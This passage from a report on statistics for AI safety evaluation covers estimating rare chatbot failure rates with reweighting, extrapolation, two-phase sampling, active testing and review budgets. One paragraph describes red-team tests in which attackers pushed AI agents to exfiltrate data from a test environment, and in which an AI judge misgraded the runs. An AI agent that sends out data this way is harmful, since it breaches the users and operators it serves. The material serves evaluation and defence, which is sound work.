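| 0% | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.02) |
| 0% | 10 | 0.86 | 11 (0.19 to 52) |
| 12% | 8 | 0.12 | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.09) |
| 61% | 110 | 1.26 | 4.6 (0.8 to 13) |
| 90% | 390 | 5.03 | 1.3 (0.9 to 2.1) |
| 97% | 19 | 1.88 | 1.1 (0.6 to 1.9) |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate was 1/77 of the direct rate, and the top of its interval was 1/50 of that rate. The interval reflects variation among the failures in the batch, so it does not account for kinds of failure missing from the batch. In the second row, one rare failure appeared once and made the estimate 11 times too high. When the altered model reproduced nearly all the failures, reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation.

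Extrapolation can work even when the batch doesn't contain every kind of failure, as long as the line stays straight. The extrapolated estimate was too low by a factor of eight in the third row and too high by a factor of five in the fifth. The second and third rows are less alarming than they look, because every failure in their direct counts was code that used a safe function but mishandled a malicious file. Failing the security test in this way doesn't show that the code was insecure.

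Making failures more common can make this problem worse. In another experiment from the same paper, moving the setting one step further along the scale barely changed the median error but made one estimate 283 times too low. A single piece of code had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at the previous setting, and that code was missing from the new batch. An evaluator who chose the setting that produced the most failures could easily make this mistake.

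Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call the problem "under-coverage". They point out that searching for a better proposal distribution can itself cause it, by concentrating on the failures that are easiest to find. Their method is designed to limit this. For simple events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, such as the appearance of particular words, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. The estimates were still imprecise. With 128 replies from GPT-2, a very small model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

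Searches that make small changes to one reply at a time can miss failures too. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a framework for generating rare outputs and estimating their probabilities. In tests by Yang and colleagues, its sampling method produced none of the events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's difficulty in reaching isolated groups of outputs.

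The problem can also appear when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues built proposal distributions for highly toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate how often the model wrote stories that were at least moderately toxic. The estimates were about 60% too low because the proposals rarely produced moderately toxic stories. The versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used the model's internal signals were off by 1% to 2%, since all their stories came from the original model.

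Evaluators can look for a missed failure by comparing two methods that rely on different assumptions. ALE gives both a reweighted and an extrapolated estimate from the same batch. In the first row of the table, the two estimates differ by a factor of 100, a clear warning that at least one is wrong. In the third row, they differ by only a factor of three, but both are at least eight times too low. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

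### What each method needs and what it can reveal

The methods require very different levels of access to a model. An outside evaluator who can only send queries and read replies cannot use most of the output-level methods.

| Method | Source of rarity | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecast | Inputs | Word probabilities, or many replies to each query |
| Reweighting from a less safe version | Outputs | The model's weights and examples of the failure |
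| ALE | Outputs | Word probabilities from two related versions |
| Cross-entropy method | Inputs | Replies to templated questions with known answers |
| Gradual search | Inputs | Replies and a score for how severe each one is |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Outputs | The ability to pause and continue replies, plus internal signals for the best results |

Yang and colleagues note that the need for examples can be circular, because finding examples of a very rare failure may be as hard as measuring its rate. The cross-entropy method has a similar difficulty, because if the first rounds contain no failures, those rounds give no information about where to search.

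None of these methods can count a kind of failure that the grader doesn't recognize, but they can reveal unexpected ways a known failure can occur. The cross-entropy method can show which names or numbers lead to the most failures, and developers could use that pattern to fix the model. The extreme-value method ranks the queries it tests by risk, but it can only predict that riskier ones exist, not identify them.

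Methods that generate unusual outputs are more useful for finding a failure mode that nobody has specified, provided that somebody reads the outputs for more than known problems. Pernice and Aranguri distinguish their extrapolation from an earlier technique that makes rare behaviors more common in order to discover them. An altered model may also do things that the original would almost never do, so the evaluator then has to estimate how often the original does them. Weighted ensemble sampling avoids this step because its weighted replies can give an unbiased estimate of how often a newly noticed failure occurs, without another run. But it favors replies that resemble the target failure, so an unrelated failure may be no easier to find than with direct sampling.

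The output-level methods also measure a rate for one query or a fixed set of queries. To estimate prevalence, an evaluator would have to apply these methods to a representative sample of real queries and average the results. Angell and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, using simulated users who ask ordinary questions. This could greatly reduce the number of replies needed if failures are mostly random. It would not help with the chatbot that fails only in conversations about one obscure drug, because the sample would still have to include one of those conversations.

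## Dividing a budget between finding failures and measuring them

A review is worth doing if its result could change what somebody does. After learning of a new failure mode, developers can repair the system, block some uses or warn people. A more precise rate matters only if the decision could still go either way. Suppose a company will release a chatbot if it has fewer than 10 serious failures per 10,000 conversations. More measurement would not change its decision if it already knows that the rate is between 1 and 3 per 10,000, but could if the range is 5 to 20.

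The answer also depends on who is asking. A hospital that buys a finished chatbot cannot repair it, so it mainly needs the rate.

### Ten thousand reviews

Suppose the company can pay for 10,000 reviews of a new version's replies to recent conversations. By the rule of three, 3,000 representative reviews without a failure would show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The company could use the other 7,000 reviews on more representative conversations or on ones that a classifier has flagged as risky. The table assumes that the classifier flags 2% of conversations and that the flagged conversations contain 80% of the failures.

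| True failure rate | Failures in 3,000 representative reviews | In 7,000 more representative reviews | In 7,000 flagged reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 70 | 2,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 7 | 280 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 28 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.03 |

If the failure rate is 1 in 100, the 3,000 representative reviews both show that the chatbot is far from ready and give developers about 30 failures to study. The company should save the other 7,000 reviews for the repaired version.

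At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewing flagged conversations finds 40 times as many failures as reviewing the same number of representative ones. But it hardly lowers the upper limit on the overall failure rate, because the company has still reviewed only about 2,940 unflagged conversations.

Adding representative reviews helps most when the true failure rate is moderately below the limit. A chatbot that fails once in 5,000 conversations meets the standard but has only a 55% chance of completing 3,000 reviews without a failure. If the company instead reviews 10,000 conversations and allows up to four failures, that chatbot passes 95% of the time. The larger review is also slightly stricter, since a chatbot that fails exactly once in 1,000 conversations passes 3% of the time instead of 5%.

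For very severe failures, neither kind of review helps much. If the company could accept a failure only once in 10 million conversations, it would need to review 30 million conversations without finding a failure to show that the chatbot was safe enough. Its money is better spent on skilled people who try to cause the failure, because if they succeeded even once, that would be reason enough to act.

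If the company plans to make repairs before the release, the main measurement should come last, because the company needs the failure rate of the repaired version. When failures are rare, it could first review 2,000 representative and 5,000 flagged conversations, make its repairs, and then review 3,000 new representative conversations. The 2,000 representative conversations in the first round have at least a 95% chance of including any given failure mode that occurs in at least about 1 in 670 conversations, even if the classifier never flags it.

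The company should also decide in advance what to do if the last 3,000 reviews contain one failure. One failure in about 4,750 reviews is still compatible with the limit, but if the company adds the extra reviews only after seeing a failure, a chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. Planning 4,750 reviews from the start, with one failure allowed, keeps that chance at 5%. It also raises the chance of passing from 55% to 75% for the chatbot with a rate of 1 in 5,000.

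Good–Turing estimates can help evaluators decide when to stop looking for new failure modes in the representative sample. If exactly three modes have appeared only once in 3,000 reviews, another 1,000 reviews would reveal about one new mode. If reviews of flagged cases have recently been revealing five new modes per 1,000, the flagged cases are a better place to look.

### Which targeted results can be weighted

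The company can use conversations selected by risk to estimate the failure rate if it draws them at random and records each one's selection probability. If it instead reviews the 500 conversations with the highest risk scores, it can count those as a separate group with a selection probability of 1, as Adaptive Bin Sampling does, but it still needs a random sample of the rest.

In free-form red teaming, nobody knows how likely a tester was to think of a particular message, so the results can't be weighted to estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. The company has to define a check for each failure the testers find, then count how often that failure occurs in a sample of real use.

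Suppose a red team finds that the chatbot sometimes recommends too much medicine for a child when the parent gives the child's weight in pounds. The company defines the situation (a question about a child's dose, with the weight in pounds) and the failure (a recommended dose above the safe maximum). It searches ten million conversations and finds the situation in 4,000 of them. Reviewers check the new version's replies to 400 of these, chosen at random, and find 60 failures, a conditional rate of 15%. Since the situation makes up 0.04% of use, the estimated prevalence, which doesn't count the failures the red team found, is about 6 per 100,000 conversations, with a standard error of 0.7.

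A uniform sample of 3,000 conversations would include only about one such question, and probably no failure. But the search can miss relevant conversations, so reviewers should also check a random sample of conversations that mention children or medicine but don't match the search.

### A cheap grader and a few experts

In two-phase sampling, a cheap grader scores a large random sample, and experts then review a subset chosen with known probabilities that depend on the scores. Suppose an automated grader checks 100,000 conversations for a fairly common failure, such as leaving out an important warning, and flags 4% of the conversations. Experts would find a real failure in 40% of the flagged conversations and 0.5% of the others, so the true prevalence is 2.08%. The company does not know these rates and can pay for 1,000 expert reviews.

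A stratified estimate takes the size of each group from the large sample and each group's failure rate from the experts' reviews. In this example, the unflagged conversations contain almost a quarter of all failures, so the experts must review some of those conversations too.

Experts can also review a uniform sample and use the grader's scores to adjust the result. This is prediction-powered inference. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the estimator for a model's failure rate, which in slightly different notation is:

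estimate = E + λ × (G − g)

E is the failure rate that experts find in the conversations they review. G is the share of all conversations that the grader flags, and g is the share it flags among those the experts review. The weight λ (lambda) controls the size of the adjustment.

Suppose G is 4%, experts find 22 failures in 1,000 conversations, and the grader flagged 42 of the same 1,000. Then E is 2.2% and g is 4.2%. The reviewed sample happens to contain a slightly higher share of flagged conversations than the full set, so the adjustment lowers the estimate from 2.2% to 2.0% with λ at 1, or to 2.12% with λ at 0.4.

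An unsuitable weight can make the estimate worse than if the company had ignored the grader, as this table shows for the same example.

| Use of 1,000 expert reviews | Failures found, on average | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample, no grader | 21 | 0.45 |
| Uniform sample, adjusted with λ = 1 | 21 | 0.53 |
| Uniform sample, adjusted with the best λ (0.395) | 21 | 0.38 |
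| 40 flagged and 960 unflagged | 21 | 0.38 |
| 224 flagged and 776 unflagged (Neyman allocation) | 93 | 0.28 |
| 500 flagged and 500 unflagged | 202 | 0.32 |

The even split finds nearly ten times as many failures as the uniform sample and still has a standard error about 30% lower. Adjusting the uniform sample improves the estimate but doesn't help experts find more failures, because it doesn't change which conversations they read.

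The best adjustment is also no more precise than sampling each group in proportion to its size. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found nearly the same thing in real data. They used three collections of human preferences between AI replies, plus a test of whether 19 systems' answers were supported by the evidence they cited. People had already judged every item, so they could compare each method's estimate with the result from all the human judgments.

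Liu, Zou and colleagues divided the items into ten groups by automatic score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. The best fixed adjustment then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main comparisons. Unequal sampling sometimes helped more, but it could also increase the error when the automatic judge was confident about items on which people's judgments varied. The researchers therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted average of the human judgments. None of the outcomes they studied was rare, however, so the study provides little evidence about failures that a proportional sample would hardly ever contain.

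Other methods try to save expert time by learning more about the grader. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates failure rates by modeling how often the grader is wrong, using data to set bounds on its error rates. This approach helped most when human labels were scarce, but it added a small bias. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) calculates the cheapest mix of human reviews, AI reviews, and AI reviews that a person then checks. Its pilot study continues until people have found a set number of items of each kind. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, finding ten examples would take about 10,000 reviews, the company's whole budget.

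A cheap grader can also badly overcount some failures and miss others. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) describes tests in which attackers tried to make AI agents send data out of a closed test environment. For one type of attack, an AI judge marked 73% to 100% of runs as successful, depending on the model, although the agents had only described the malicious commands and sent nothing. For another type, the judge marked none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs as successful, although the agent had run network commands in 30% of them. Experts who reviewed only the runs that the judge flagged would have caught the false alarms but missed all the runs with network commands.

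### When earlier results guide the next choice

Reviewers who find a failure tend to look at similar cases next. This helps them find more failures, but it also means that a plain average of their results overestimates how often failures occur.

Suppose a pool has four conversations. A and B are similar and both contain a failure, while C and D contain none, so the true failure rate is 50%. A reviewer has time to read two and picks the first at random. If it contains a failure, the reviewer next picks the similar conversation with 80% probability and each of the other two with 10% probability. If it does not, the reviewer picks the second at random from the remaining three. Over many repetitions, the reviewed conversations have an average failure rate of about 62%.

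Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, showed how to remove this bias. With N items in the pool and M reviews, the result of the review at position m gets the weight:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

Here q is the item's chance of being picked at that step. If all the remaining items were equally likely to be picked, the weight is 1. Items the reviewer favored get a smaller weight, and items the reviewer was less likely to pick get a larger one. The estimate is the sum of the weighted results divided by M.

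In the example, the first conversation always has a weight of 1. If the reviewer finds a failure first and follows up on it to find a second, the second conversation has a weight of 1/(3 × 0.8), or 0.42, and the estimate is (1 + 0.42)/2, or 71%. If the reviewer instead picks C or D after the first failure, the estimate is 50%. The estimates average exactly 50% over all possible pairs.

As with other weighted estimates, every remaining item needs some chance of selection at each step. The reviewer can base the probabilities on everything learned so far but has to set and record them before each draw.

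*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) used the correction to evaluate models with fewer labels. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how wrong the tested model will be on each item. The program draws the next item with a probability proportional to that prediction, subject to a minimum for every item. Somebody labels the item, and the surrogate can then be updated with the new label. On two sets of images, this method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision. On a harder set, it needed about half as many.

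The surrogate has to be able to identify the tested model's mistakes. Kossen and colleagues used an image classifier as its own surrogate, choosing items by its uncertainty, and in one experiment this gave worse results than random sampling. The classifier made some mistakes with high confidence, so those items were unlikely to be selected and had very large weights when they were. A group of separately trained models worked better because their predictions differed from the tested model's on many of these items.

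### Tests on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation for large models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model as the surrogate, gave it a few labeled examples in its prompt, and did not update it again. On four tasks that involved classifying short texts, the typical estimation error was 32% lower than with random sampling. A model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one with 70 billion.

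The method failed when the 70-billion-parameter model guided its own evaluation on a set of movie reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. They examined the 45 reviews on which the tested model seemed most mistaken and found that 75% were mislabeled. The problem disappeared when they removed 136 such suspicious reviews. The surrogate probably predicted that the model would be right about these reviews, so it gave them small selection probabilities, and the wrong labels then received large weights in the estimate.

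The weighted method is harder to apply when models give longer answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. Two versions of the method did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the weights, which become very large when a surrogate is confident about a question that is difficult for the tested model.

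The researchers had a smaller model answer each question ten times, then grouped the questions by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They sampled more heavily from the groups with more variation. This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision.

The sampling was only mildly unequal. The formula adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which cannot exceed 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's, apart from rounding. On one benchmark, sampling at these rates reduced the mean squared error to an average of 84% of that from random sampling, compared with 91% for proportional sampling from the same groups and 83% for the best possible allocation. The method is much better suited to measuring failures than to finding them, because its sample would contain at most about 1.7 times as many failures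 as a random one.

Researchers have also combined active testing with prediction-powered inference. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) use easily obtained predictions to adjust the weighted estimate, and choose items to label where those predictions are likely to be wrong. Their method outperformed existing ones on tabular and image data, but they did not test it on language models. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) also uses predictions both to choose items and to adjust the estimate, and it updates the predictions as labels arrive.

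Choosing sample sizes in stages causes the same bias as adapting after every review. Suppose a company uses a small pilot sample to decide how many more conversations to review in each group. If the pilot happens to find no failures in a group, the company reviews few more conversations there, so the misleading result still has much of its effect on the estimate. If the pilot finds unusually many failures, further reviews dilute that result. An estimate that combines all the results is therefore too low on average.

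In the experiment by Liu, Zou and colleagues, cautious use of a pilot reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems that cited evidence, but the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Cautious use of a pilot helped in only one of eight comparisons using preference data.

### Counting birds and counting failures

Active testing estimates how often a model is wrong. Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measurement*, adapted the approach to estimate a total, such as the number of birds in a photograph. They divide the photograph into tiles and train a model to predict the number of birds in each. The program draws a tile with a probability proportional to its predicted count, and a person counts the birds in it. Each step gives a new estimate:

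total = count in tiles already labeled + count in the new tile ÷ its selection probability

The same formula could be used to estimate the number of chatbot failures in batches of conversations. If reviewers have already found 30 failures, and a new batch with a selection probability of 0.02 contains four, the new estimate is 30 + 4/0.02, or 230. The final estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from all the steps. Later steps generally get more weight because the model has improved and fewer unlabeled batches are left.

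One photograph, divided into 1,426 tiles, contained 12,486 swallows. After people had labeled 50 tiles, Active Measurement estimated 11,977 swallows, give or take 1,076. It did better than an estimator modeled on prediction-powered inference that relied on labels from randomly chosen tiles and kept the same model throughout. Hamilton and colleagues also estimated bird numbers from weather radar at 11 stations. After training on 40 labeled days, the model's own counts were typically off by 279%. Active Measurement was off by 23% after the same 40 days and by 6% after 200.

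Finding and measuring are compatible here, because the tiles with the most birds contribute most to both. They are less compatible for chatbot failures, because the model may predict almost none in a batch that contains a new failure mode. A company would therefore need to set a minimum selection probability, as Kossen and colleagues did.

### Very small budgets

Some evaluators can run only 10 or 50 tests and want to know where a model is weak. Saban compared six ways of choosing those tests from 1,253 difficult tasks. He sorted the tasks into 25 groups, mostly by which of 18 models had failed them. To test a model, he rebuilt the groups without it and checked how well a small sample reproduced its ranking of groups from most failed to least failed. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

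| Method | 10 tasks | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Balanced across benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Most uncertain tasks | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Spread across failure groups | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Spreading the tasks across failure groups was clearly better with 10 and 50 tasks but not with 100 or more. Saban attributes the advantage to a rule that guarantees each group three tasks. But 25 groups would need 75 tasks, so the rule cannot have applied fully with 10 or 50 tasks unless there were fewer rebuilt groups.

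He also compared dividing the tasks equally among the groups with dividing them in proportion to group size. With 10 or 25 tasks, equal division recovered nothing, while proportional division scored about 0.95. With 100 or more tasks, equal division was slightly better. These scores are all unrealistically high because the tested models had helped define the groups.

A sample that reveals weaknesses can be a poor guide to overall performance. With 25 tasks, spreading them across failure groups ranked the models by overall accuracy less well than the other five methods did, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.72 for random selection. The models' scores also don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because four leading models were used to filter the pool, and any task that all four passed was removed.

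### Failures used for a repair

Suppose a company reviews 3,000 representative conversations, finds six failures and trains the chatbot to handle those six correctly. It then runs the same 3,000 again and finds none. If the chatbot has learned only the six correct replies, its failure rate on new conversations is still about 2 in 1,000, although the rule of three would put it below 1 in 1,000.

Weighting cannot correct this. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between the bias caused by selecting items unequally, which their weights remove, and the bias caused by evaluating a model on its own training data. The second bias remains even if the original sample was representative, because the repair has made the reviewed conversations different from the unreviewed ones.

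Rerunning old failures can show that a repair has not worked, but passing results show only that the chatbot can handle those examples. To learn whether the repair works more widely, the company can randomly split the known failures of each mode in half before developers see them. Developers use one half. Evaluators test the repaired version on the other half and rerun the old version on it to account for regression to the mean.

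Even this comparison covers only known failure modes, and a repair can cause new ones. To estimate the overall rate, the company needs a new representative sample, and another after every further repair based on the results. This is a good reason to save part of the budget until the first release candidate is ready.

### One program or two

Two separate programs are easier to explain and check. A result such as two failures in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations is easy to understand. A weighted estimate also depends on a risk score, a set of selection probabilities and sometimes a model that changes during the evaluation. A mistake in any of these could bias the result without any obvious sign.

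A disputed judgment can also shift the estimated rate more in a weighted sample than in a uniform one. In the even split of 1,000 expert reviews, each unflagged failure represents 192 of the 100,000 conversations, and each flagged failure represents eight. Changing the judgment on one unflagged conversation therefore moves the estimated rate by 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.1 in a uniform sample of the same size.

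Separate programs also make it easier to assign the two jobs to people with different incentives. A red team should get credit for finding failures, and developers need to see what it finds. The people who measure the rate should have no stake in whether it is high or low, and they should not show developers their sample until they have finished. A regulator or customer has more reason to trust a rate if the developer could not choose the cases or see them in advance.

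However, running separate programs wastes information. In the two-phase example, one weighted sample was better than a uniform sample of the same size, both for finding failures and for estimating how often they occur. In the tax audit experiment, one combined sample also did better than separate random and targeted audits when the estimate had to be unbiased.

The combined approach best suits a system already in use, where failures are fairly common, a cheap grader works reasonably well and evaluators can repeat the same procedure every day. A separate uniform sample is better for a release decision that may depend on whether 3,000 conversations contain zero failures or one. For such a decision, risk weighting adds little to what the company can rule out, and a simple result is easier to defend.

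A company can also include a uniform sample in a combined program. For example, one team draws and grades 3,000 conversations at random and keeps them from the developers. Another team draws 4,000 more, setting each conversation's chance of selection by its risk and recording that probability, and shares every failure it finds with the developers. The company can then combine both sets in a weighted estimate and compare it with the rate from the uniform sample alone. If the two differ by more than chance can explain, the company should check the weights and the grading for mistakes before relying on either estimate.
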